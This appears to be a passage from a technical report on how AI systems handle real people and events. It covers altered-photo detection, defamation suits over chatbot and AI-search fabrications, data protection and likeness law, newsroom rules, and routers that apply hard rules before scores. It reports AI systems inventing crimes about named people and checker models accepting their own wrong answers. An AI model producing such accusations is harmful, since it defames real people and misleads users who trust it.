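Even when the prompt told the models to check people, objects and dates, only Gemini 3.8 Flash gave well-founded answers for more than half of the altered pictures (55.1%). GPT-5.6 came next with 36.0%. Added people were especially hard to detect. Without that instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave well-founded answers for 27.5% of pictures with a wrong person and 79.2% of those with a wrong object, such as a jet airliner in a scene from 1900. Every other model was below 10% for people. The three strongest models correctly answered at least 80% of written questions about whether the person could have been present, so they probably failed to recognise the added face.

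The models also described famous pictures from memory. In 132 pictures, the researchers replaced a public figure's face with an artificial one and asked who was in the picture. One model still named the original person in 72.7% of its answers. When shown only the faces, the open model Kimi-K3 could tell the new face from the original in 55 of 119 cases. In those 55 cases, it judged the whole altered photograph authentic 63.6% of the time.

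Adding a caption with the true event and date did little to help models detect wrongly inserted people. On 145 pictures with the added person near the edge, no model gave well-founded answers for more than two extra pictures after seeing the caption. Cropping out the familiar part of the scene and keeping the caption worked better. This increased the rate of well-founded answers for all 21 models that had recognised most of the scenes and detected at least a tenth of the fakes, although the rates mostly remained low.

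A checker should therefore examine a picture in parts. It can crop each face, compare it with reference photographs without showing the model the rest of the scene, and then look up whether that person was at the event. This matters even more for a small-town mayor, whom the model may not recognise. If the search finds no record of the mayor at the protest, the checker should report the scene as unconfirmed, however realistic the picture looks.

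## Rules on depicting real people and events

Estimating accuracy is not enough to decide whether a system should fulfill some requests about real people. A realistic nude picture of a mayor, for example, is objectionable because the mayor never agreed to it, and a more accurate picture does more harm.

Defamation law also applies to individual statements, not to average accuracy. If a chatbot describes a million people a day and falsely accuses 0.001% of them of a crime, it accuses ten innocent people a day. Each of them may have a legal claim, and the chatbot's accuracy about everyone else is not a defence.

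A true statement can be unlawful too. In 2014 the European Union's highest court heard the case of a man whose name still brought up old newspaper notices about his debts in online searches. The notices were accurate, but the court ruled that people can have a search engine remove links to such information from the results for their name when it is no longer relevant. A router that measured only the chance of an error would not have flagged the notices.

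An operator therefore needs fixed rules as well as scores. The best evidence for what those rules should be comes from cases in which AI systems generated false accusations against people and companies.

### A false murder story with true details

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role who has never been accused of a crime. According to the complaint the privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him, when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder a third. It added that the boys were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020 and that he was serving 21 years in prison.

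Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. Some of these matches may be chance, since Trondheim is a reasonable guess for a Norwegian. But the matches would make the story far more believable to a neighbour or employer, who could confirm the harmless parts and might then trust the rest.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about him. noyb also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

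In its complaint, noyb argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. Ireland's regulator took the lead anyway, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

Abstention would have prevented the harm. noyb says in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that ChatGPT stopped telling the story once it began searching the web when users ask who someone is. Search helps here mainly by showing that the web holds little about a private person. The system should then reply that it found no reliable information instead of filling the gap from its weights. It would have been enough to bar the system from stating, from its weights alone, that a named person committed a crime.

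### Wolf River Electric

Searching doesn't help if the system then writes something its sources don't support. In September 2024, managers at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, found that Google's AI-written search answers said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. According to PPC Land, Google's cited sources included news articles and a press release from the attorney general about real lawsuits against other solar firms and lenders. None of the cited sources mentioned Wolf River.

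One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the company's chief executive told them the claims were false. A non-profit withdrew from projects worth $174,044. The company documented about $388,000 in cancelled contracts, but it claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024 alone and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the mistake, but one search still returned the false claim in November 2025.

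Wolf River sued in a state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to a federal court in June. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had moved it more than 30 days after a letter setting out the $24.7 million claim. The ruling decided only which court hears the case. The law blog post describes the suit as stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. In the United States, a private plaintiff generally has to prove only negligence, while a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

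The system should have returned the source itself here. A user who opened the attorney general's press release would have seen that Wolf River was not on its list of firms. Checking each sentence against its citation would also have worked. For accusations, that check can be strict, requiring the cited page to name the person or company and state the accusation. Ordinary software can check for the name.

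### Other suits over AI output

In several other cases, the source texts connect the person with somebody else's crime. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as the criminal in cases he had covered. The law firm Haynes Boone describes Battle v. Microsoft, in which Bing's AI search confused a man with a convicted namesake. A court sent that dispute to arbitration. James Keene worked undercover against a suspected serial killer, and his story became the television series *Black Bird*. He says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women.

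Keene's case also shows why a correction has to last. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his amended complaint of 14 October 2026. Keene says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and received a private apology, but that the claim that he was serving a life sentence reappeared in an AI Overview in June 2026. A court allowed part of his case to proceed in September, but his allegations remain unproven. If they are true, a stored correction that the system checked before every answer about Keene would have prevented the repeats.

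Notice also matters in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, which a Delaware judge refused to dismiss in July (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). Starbuck lists 22 false outputs from August to October 2025, including invented criminal convictions, and says he sent Google's legal department two written warnings before the first of these outputs. The judge held that ignoring such warnings could be evidence of the fault a public figure has to prove. The judge assumed that Starbuck's allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, but some are weak. For example, he alleges that Google's AI "admitted" to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him, but a chatbot could easily have invented that number.

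Google argued that its warnings to users defeat the claim, citing Walters v. OpenAI. In that case a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false statement didn't believe it. Adams replied that Delaware law doesn't require the reader to believe the statement, and put off deciding what effect any disclaimer has.

On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims about companies in AI Overviews, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of its order, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. They also found that it combined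 material from several sites in a structure none of them had, according to PPC Land. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

The Munich reasoning gives operators a legal reason to prefer returning a source, because the more a system rewrites and combines, the harder it is to argue that it only pointed to someone else's words. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two American suits over a milder form of the problem, in which the plaintiffs complain that AI summaries overstated accusations in real documents. By the blog's count, these were the eighth and ninth such suits in US courts. Quoting the exact allegation and naming whoever made it would remove most of that risk.

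### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay.

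The reference to purpose resembles fidelity need, since how accurate data must be depends on their use. But each person has a right to correction, even of small errors, whatever the system's average accuracy. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier noyb complaint to Austria's regulator about a public figure's date of birth. OpenAI answered that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in replies to certain prompts.

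This is technically understandable, because the weights contain no entry for a birthday that an engineer could edit. noyb objects that blocked data remain in the system and that the law covers internal data too. A router can do better than a block by storing the right date and supplying it whenever someone asks, so users would see accurate information even if the weights never change. It is unclear whether that satisfies Article 16, because no regulator has ruled on the complaint. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the complaint also went to Ireland and was still pending.

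A disclaimer probably isn't enough to meet the accuracy principle of data protection law. In a 2024 report, a task force of European data protection authorities called warnings about ChatGPT's errors helpful but insufficient, though it described its views as preliminary.

Enforcement has been limited. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over its legal basis for training, its transparency and its lack of age checks. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine, which was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. The article adds that regulators also got companies to change products without fining them. For example, OpenAI introduced an opt-out from training after Italy's temporary ban in 2023.

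Dataconomy reports that OpenAI has promised Canada's regulators to clarify how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's output and to stop its models from sharing information about public figures' underage relatives.

### Labelling and likeness laws

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. For an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure may take a form that doesn't spoil the work.

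Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, AI-written text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't need one if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Sending text to human review can therefore affect whether it needs a label, as well as how accurate it is. Complying with Article 50 doesn't make an output lawful to publish, however, since a fabricated picture of a real mayor taking a bribe can be defamatory even if it is labelled.

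Likeness laws depend mainly on whether the person depicted consented. In the United States, most are state laws, but a federal law covers intimate images. The table lists some of the main rules, with Denmark's proposal for comparison.

| Law | Main rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Protects a person's name, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice, against unauthorised use | In force since 1 July 2024 |
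| California, AB 1836 | Requires consent for digital replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings, for 70 years after death | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| United States, Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images of people without consent, including AI-made ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Ban since 19 May 2025, removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
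| Denmark, draft change to copyright law | Would let people object to realistic digital imitations of their face or voice, until 50 years after death | Published in 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 |

The Danish draft exempts satire and social criticism, within limits. An operator should confirm what the Danish parliament adopted before relying on the draft. The NO FAKES Act, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas.

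Some states also regulate the tools themselves. Minnesota bans "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block the ban. A router can only refuse requests that such a ban covers, because neither retrieval nor human review would make them legal.

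### Wikipedia, newsrooms and documentary makers

Publishers that regularly depict real people have their own rules, which are often stricter than the law. English Wikipedia's policy on living people requires editors to remove, without waiting for a discussion, any contentious claim that lacks a good source. Editors must also seriously consider leaving out an accusation of crime against someone who isn't a public figure until that person is convicted. Wikipedia's image policy bars AI-generated pictures of living people from articles about them, except in marginal cases, which editors decide individually.

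Under guidance the Associated Press issued in August 2023, its journalists treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. They may not use generative AI to add anything to a photograph or remove anything from one. The agency may show an AI-made picture if the picture is the subject of a story and is clearly labeled.

Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, published rules in June 2023 that require full disclosure of AI-generated content. It also ruled out using AI-generated voices or faces to disguise confidential sources and kept to blurring and silhouettes, which audiences already understand.

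Documentary makers allow more. David France's film *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) did what CBC rules out by replacing the faces of gay and lesbian people fleeing persecution with other people's, so that viewers could see their expressions without being able to identify them. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, published guidelines in 2024 that accept generated material but ask producers to prefer real archive footage where it exists. The guidelines also ask producers to tell viewers what is artificial, such as with on-screen text or a distinct visual style, to keep records of how they made it, and to take particular care when simulating real people, including over consent.

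The guidelines respond to films such as *Roadrunner* (2021), about the late chef Anthony Bourdain. Its director used AI to recreate Bourdain's voice reading words from an email he had written. A fact-checker comparing the words with the email would have found no error, but Bourdain had never spoken them, and viewers of the film weren't told that.

Under all these rules, nobody should change a real photograph or recording without disclosing it, and a person is responsible for what appears. The rules differ most on labelled reconstructions. A documentary may show one, but Wikipedia would usually reject the same picture if it showed a living person, even with a clear caption.

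Part of the reason is probably that a film-maker controls what the audience sees before and after the reconstruction and can keep a label on screen throughout. Wikipedia invites people to copy its pictures, and people often copy them without the captions. A chatbot is much closer to Wikipedia, since a user can download a picture and post it anywhere. Its operator should therefore be wary of adopting the documentary rule without a film-maker's control over context.

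### The case against strict rules

Strict rules also block legitimate work, especially satire, which needs recognisable targets. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a well-known preacher because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact. A rule requiring consent from everyone depicted would let politicians block caricatures of themselves.

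Mandatory labels can also be a burden. A 2024 California law on deceptive election content required parodies to carry a label in text at least as large as any other text in the video. The maker of a Kamala Harris parody objected that the label would have filled the whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October.

A ban on generated scenes with real people would limit history teaching. No photographs exist of most past events, and nobody can ask the participants for permission. The ban would keep a drawing of Julius Caesar's murder out of a classroom, although textbooks have printed such drawings for generations. Artists and novelists also depict real people in invented scenes to make a point about them. These are strong reasons to ban only depictions such as nonconsensual sexual images, and to use labels or an obvious drawing style for other depictions.

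Blocking names causes the clearest unintended harm. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, the mayor whom it had falsely linked to bribery. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake. A name filter blocks answers about everyone who shares the name, not just the person who complained. It also blocks accurate answers about that person, such as the fact that Hood reported the bribes.

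Blocking a false claim about a person is better than blocking the person's name. The system could store the statement "Brian Hood, former mayor of Hepburn Shire, was guilty of bribery" as false and check drafts about him against it. This takes more computation than matching a name, and the system may miss an accusation that is worded differently. But users could still ask about other people named Brian Hood, or about the former mayor's work in office.

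### Applying rules before scores

A router can apply such rules by first removing the routes they forbid, then choosing the remaining route with the lowest total loss from expected errors and fees, as before.

Even a very large penalty isn't equivalent to a rule, because the router still weighs it against other penalties. Suppose an operator sets a penalty of 1,000 for a sexual image made without consent and a penalty of 5 for a refusal. If the system estimates a 0.1% chance that the person hasn't consented, the expected penalty for making the image is 1, which is less than the penalty for refusing, so it makes the image. Over a million such requests, it would make about 1,000 images of people who hadn't consented. A rule that requires evidence of consent doesn't allow this trade-off and gives users less reason to describe requests in ways that lower the estimated risk.

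Many rules depend on facts that aren't in the request. The table gives a default for when the system can't establish them.

| Rule | Fact needed | Can the system find it? | Default if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual image of a real person without consent | Whether the person is real and has agreed | Rarely | Refuse |
| No accusation without a source that names the person | What the source says and whom it means | Usually | Abstain or refer |
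| No repeat of a claim that the operator has accepted as false | Past corrections | Yes, if the operator stores them | Check a fresh source |
| No realistic replica without consent, where the law requires it | Consent, date of death and place of publication | Partly | Use a drawing, or omit the person |
| No private details about a public figure's minor relative | Age and family relationship | Sometimes | Leave out the relative |
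| Label realistic pictures of real people or events | Whether viewers could take the picture for real | Usually | Add the label |

Consent is the hardest fact to establish. A user can type "I am the mayor and I agree", and the system can't verify this from the text. An operator could require the person to confirm through their own account, as some video apps do, and could let them withdraw consent later. Even then, the mayor's consent to a birthday video doesn't cover a campaign advertisement.

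Establishing whether someone is alive is easier, but the information may be missing or out of date. Wikipedia sensibly presumes that anyone born within the past 115 years is alive unless a reliable source confirms their death. A router could do the same, though under California's rule some restrictions continue after death.

A rule is also only as reliable as the system that detects when it applies. If few requests break a rule, even a good detector may flag mostly legitimate ones, as with the classifiers for factual accuracy. Many of these mistakes may affect satirists and people who share a famous name. For sexual images, an operator can accept these mistakes and refuse flagged requests. For caricatures, the system should respond to a flag by asking what the user wants, or by sending the request to a human reviewer if one is available. Users whom the system wrongly refuses need a way to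 appeal.

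## Testing the router as a whole

Each part of a router can pass its own test while the whole system gives too many false answers, so an operator has to count the errors that reach users and trace where they came from.

Suppose 1,000 requests need high accuracy. The router misses 5% of them, so the model answers those 50 from memory and gets 15 wrong (30%). The other 950 go to retrieval, which produces 38 wrong answers (4%). A final check catches half of those 38 and lets 19 through, so users receive 34 wrong answers in total.

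| Improvement | Errors on missed requests | Errors after retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Half as many misses | 7.5 | 19.5 | 27 |
| Half as many uncaught retrieval errors | 15 | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| Both | 7.5 | 9.75 | 17.25 |

Halving the uncaught retrieval errors helps slightly more than halving the missed requests. The missed requests are only 5% of the total but cause 44% of the errors. If the router misses more than about 6.7% of the requests, halving the misses helps more, so an operator has to measure the miss rate before deciding which to work on first.

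Lowering the miss rate by one percentage point prevents 2.8 errors, as many as raising the check's catch rate by about 7 points. But a router that misses less usually flags more ordinary requests, and a stricter check rejects more correct answers. If the check rejects 5% of the 912 correct retrieved answers, the system has to withhold or refer about 46 good answers along with the 19 bad ones.

### Why multiplying error rates misleads

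Suppose a search fails to find the right page for 10% of requests, and the final check misses 10% of wrong answers. Both can fail together more often than the 1% that multiplying the two rates suggests. If one request in ten concerns an obscure person, and each part fails on 64% of those requests and 4% of the rest, each part still fails 10% of the time on average. But both fail together on 4.2% of all requests and on 41% of those about obscure people.

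There is good evidence that search has such weak spots. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that uses retrieval to answer questions about pictures. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly for subjects with more than 10,000 Wikipedia views a month and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. In 26% of the failures that people examined, the subject was missing from the document collection. Even when a page exists, a search may rank it too low. *RPDR* (2026) describes retrievers that match a common name such as John and overlook the rarer part that identifies the person.

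Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often retrievers find a subject when given a text about something related to it, such as an architectural style when the target is a church. The older retriever Contriever put the right subject among the top 50 of 800 candidates only about 11% of the time, when chance would give 6%. This task is harder than looking up a mayor by name. Before anyone ran a search, a small model could partly predict which subjects a retriever would miss, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. An operator could use such predictions to choose which people to test.

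A check can share the weaknesses of the model it checks. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images without being told which model had written each one. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a check on the generator's real errors, because a check can do very well on artificial errors and still miss real ones.

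### What a test should report

To test the router as a whole, it is useful to compare it with a perfect router that always picks the best route. If the router's choices lead to a total loss of 120, counting errors and fees, and the best choices would have led to a loss of 80, the router's loss is 1.5 times the minimum.

Luck can make the perfect router look better than it should. If four routes all guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, at least one is right 94% of the time, and the perfect router gets credit for choosing it because the choice is made after the results are known. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) describes this bias and corrects for it. Running each route several times also reduces the bias.

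The test should report errors on high-need requests separately, because a combined error rate would hide them among a large number of low-need requests, such as requests for limericks. It should also separate kinds of error, because they can do very different amounts of harm. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*, the think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbots' answers about elections, including a wrong election date and an invented expenses scandal.

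Coverage and error rates also need to be broken down by the fame, language and region of the person described. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently more hallucination in languages with less training text, especially Icelandic. For the smallest model, up to 60% of answers contained at least one hallucination.

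*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One model correctly named the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but got it wrong in the other three languages. The confidence scores used to detect wrong answers usually lost much less accuracy than the answers did. However, detectors trained only on English examples did poorly in other languages, so an operator needs some labelled answers in each language it serves.

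A test set drawn from a public database will leave out many of the people on whom the system most needs testing. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that people with Global South nationalities appear in Wikidata at 0.27 times the expected rate, and people born in rural places at 0.07 times. An operator could add names from local newspapers and council websites. The test set also needs enough questions about each small group, because even if the system makes no errors in 100 answers about rural mayors, its true error rate for them could plausibly be as high as 3%.

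The search tests should use the full document collection. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) tested the same 143 questions on ten passages and on a full Wikipedia-based collection, and the share of correct passages retrieved fell sharply with the larger collection.

The report should also include needless searches and refusals. Researchers often call a search needless if the model would have answered correctly without it. That is reasonable for trivia questions, but a correct "no" to the fraud question may be a lucky guess that was worth confirming, so it is better to count needless searches only among low-need requests. A refusal is needless if some permitted route would have given an accurate answer.

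### Whether rewording changes the route

The same question should get an equally careful route however the user phrases it. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had 12 people rewrite 600 questions twice each without changing the meaning. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the rewrites changed the decision on whether to search in up to 55% of cases. Artificial spelling mistakes lowered accuracy on multi-step questions from 63.4% to 50.6% for a system that plans its own searches.

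One failure shows how a small change can lead to a larger error. A user asked about the director of the film *Harvest: 3,000 Years* but mistyped the title. The system's early searches were fine, but it later searched for a "korean movie director", although nobody had mentioned Korea. Its searches then missed the pages with the answer.

An operator can test the router by asking the fraud question as a formal enquiry, as a hurried message with typing errors, and as a request for a joke about the mayor's "fraud trial". The main figure to report is how often rewording leads to a less careful route, because a switch to a more careful one, such as from free generation to retrieval, does little harm. Stability alone doesn't show that a router works well, since one that sent everything to free generation would also be stable. People can also deliberately word requests to mislead a router.

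### Whether learned routers beat simple ones

Most published evaluations test routers that choose among language models, but their results still give reason to be wary of complicated designs. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, found that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router, which picks the model that did best on the most similar past questions, matched or beat more complex routers.

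In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95% accuracy and the best method 77.01%. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a router that always made the best choice. On the one benchmark where the researchers checked, little of that gap was due to luck. Questions that few of the models could answer accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Combining ten times as much training data with larger text encoders and more thorough training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

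The researchers suspect that a question's wording contains too little information to predict which model will answer it correctly, and they suggest letting routers see part of each model's answer. This is also promising for requests about people, because a draft that names a crime, or a search that finds no page about the mayor, can give a router much more information than the question alone.

*LLMRouterBench* has one part on small models of similar size and another on large commercial models. The table gives results for the small models, as listed in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026). It also includes *RAGRouter-Bench*, which is closer to the choice this report covers because its routers choose between answering from memory and four kinds of retrieval. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

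| Test | Random choice | Best fixed choice | Best router | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMRouterBench, 20 small models | 48.8 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 91.6 |
| RAGRouter-Bench with DeepSeek-V3 | 39.1 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 60.8 |
| RAGRouter-Bench with Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 40.6 |

Learned routers beat the best fixed choice in each row, but by at most about 4 points. On the small models, always using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1%, slightly more than the best router. This suggests that the routers mostly learned to recognise topics.

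For the large models, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the strongest single model. It could also match GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money. Several other routers failed to beat GPT-5, and the commercial service OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different set of models.

*RAGRouter-Bench* also shows that the share of correctly chosen routes can be misleading. Its routers picked the correct label up to 63% of the time with Llama and up to 47% with DeepSeek-V3, yet the Llama system gave far fewer right answers. One of the labels was that no route would give a right answer, which was often true for Llama, the weaker model.

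*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) compared 12 routers on about 8,400 questions, measuring accuracy, cost, speed and consistency when questions were reworded. Microsoft's Azure router came first overall, but GPT-5's built-in router came seventh and the commercial router Not Diamond came last. Many routers, including commercial ones, often changed their choice when the wording changed. All of these tests give a wrong date and a false accusation the same weight, so an operator can use them to choose a starting design but not to decide whether that design is safe for questions about people.

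### Drift and recalibration

A router that passes its tests can become unreliable without any change to its own code. The facts may change (a mayor resigns, for example), a provider may replace the model, or a search engine may rank different pages first. Suppose 95% of the old model's answers above 90% confidence were right. A new model may be more accurate overall but also report higher confidence, so that only 85% of its answers above 90% confidence are right. The old threshold would then triple the error rate among the answers it lets through. Conformal guarantees also no longer apply after such changes.

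Newly published web pages can improve some of a chatbot's answers but introduce errors into others. Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims in the news, then repeated the questions after publishing its own fact checks. Every model that had been wrong about a fake Ryanair picture answered correctly the second time. On another question, xAI's Grok no longer made its original mistake but wrongly claimed that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

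The operator should therefore keep a set of questions with known answers and rerun it whenever a model or search tool changes, and on a regular schedule in between. With 400 questions, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Some questions should stay the same so that results are comparable, while others should come from recent requests. Someone also has to update the answers when facts change, such as when a city elects a new mayor, or correct responses will be marked wrong.

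If accuracy at a given confidence level has changed, the operator should refit the mapping from confidence scores to accuracy and recalculate the thresholds. The harm assigned to each type of error can stay the same, since a false accusation is equally harmful whichever model produced it. For an image generator, the operator also has to recheck which subjects need a search.

### Random audits and logs

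A fixed set of test questions can't reveal every new kind of mistake, so people should also check a random sample of real answers, including those the router classified as safe. Reviewers' verdicts can't replace this sample because they cover only the requests the router sent to them.

A simple random sample may contain very few of the worst cases. Suppose the 1,000 high-need requests are among 10,000 in total, and the router treats 9,050 as ordinary, including the 50 high-need requests it missed. A random sample of 200 from the 9,050 would contain about one missed request. If 1,000 of the 9,050 name a real person, and these include all 50 missed requests, a random sample of 200 from the 1,000 would contain about ten.

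Auditors should therefore check a larger share of the requests that name people, and weight the results to correct for this. If they check one in five requests with names and one in 100 without, each error they find in a request with a name counts as five, and each error in a request without one counts as 100.

Auditors also need a log of how the system reached each answer. It should record the estimated accuracy requirement, the confidence score, the threshold, the route, the model version, the search queries and the result of each check. The system should also save the passages it used and when it retrieved them, because a web page may have changed by the time someone complains. Such logs contain sensitive questions and accusations, so the operator should restrict access to them and delete them once the period for audits and complaints ends.

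### Provenance marks on the output

Provenance marks can keep part of the operator's log with a picture after it leaves the operator's system. The best-known standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed list of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that some cameras, Adobe's editing software and image generators already support it. An operator could use the standard to record that a picture of the mayor is AI-generated and which reference photograph the system used.

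The signature lets software detect whether anyone has altered the statements. It can also reveal changes to the file, except in certain parts that the standard excludes, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). A signer can make a false statement, so *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) goes too far in describing this check as assurance that the signed information is accurate. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that the check also can't establish that the scene itself is true. Credentials could correctly show that the mayor's picture came from an AI system without establishing whether the mayor attended the protest.

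Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove C2PA credentials, and users can easily delete them on purpose, so the absence of credentials is no evidence that a picture is a real photograph. Treating every picture without credentials as suspicious would work only if nearly all cameras and editing tools added them and nearly all websites preserved them.

An invisible watermark, like the one that helped Full Fact identify the fake Eiffel Tower protest, changes the picture itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that good watermarks survive most processing and withstand more changes than C2PA credentials. They hold less information, but they can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. A watermark isn't conclusive, because copying one into another picture is difficult but possible. How well watermarks survive depends on the service, and an operator can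 measure this by posting marked pictures on the sites its users favour and downloading them again.

### The fraud question from start to finish

Suppose prosecutors charged a small-town mayor with fraud in March 1998 and dropped the case that November. A user asks a chatbot whether the mayor ever faced a fraud charge. An accurate answer is that prosecutors charged the mayor but later dropped the case.

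The chatbot has to establish which mayor the user means. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that answered a question about Monica Lozano with companies connected to Mariano and Santiago Lozano. If the chatbot makes a similar mistake, it may find a real court report about someone else, and every later check could confirm that the report supports the answer. Asking the user for the town would prevent this.

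The router then rates how accurate the answer must be. A direct question about a crime should get the highest rating, but a request for a funny poem about the mayor's "fraud trial" may get a low one, and the model could then invent a conviction.

Next, an operator's rule against making accusations from memory would stop the model from inventing a conviction, but not from wrongly denying one. The model may answer "no" every time with 99.5% confidence and so pass a 99% threshold. The rule should therefore also cover denials of wrongdoing and send the question to a search.

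The search may fail because the only reports are in a local newspaper's paper archive, and the system might then report "no record found" as "the mayor never faced a charge". If the system finds only the March report, the evidence seems sufficient, and it may never search for the outcome.

Even when it has both reports, the system can still write "convicted" instead of "charged". A checker based on the same model may accept the mistake. Copying the relevant sentences from the reports avoids it. In the European Union, the operator also has to consider whether information about such an old, abandoned case is still relevant enough to show.

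If the reports conflict, the system should refer the question to a reviewer with access to court records. The reviewer may be busy, or may trust a confidently worded draft without checking the records. If no reviewer is available, the system should abstain.

Suppose everything works and the user reads that prosecutors charged the mayor in March 1998 and dropped the case in November. A month later, the newspaper reorganises its website and the November report disappears from the search results. The next user who asks learns only about the charge. Rerunning the question in the regular tests would reveal the change, and the saved passages would let staff restore the missing part of the answer.
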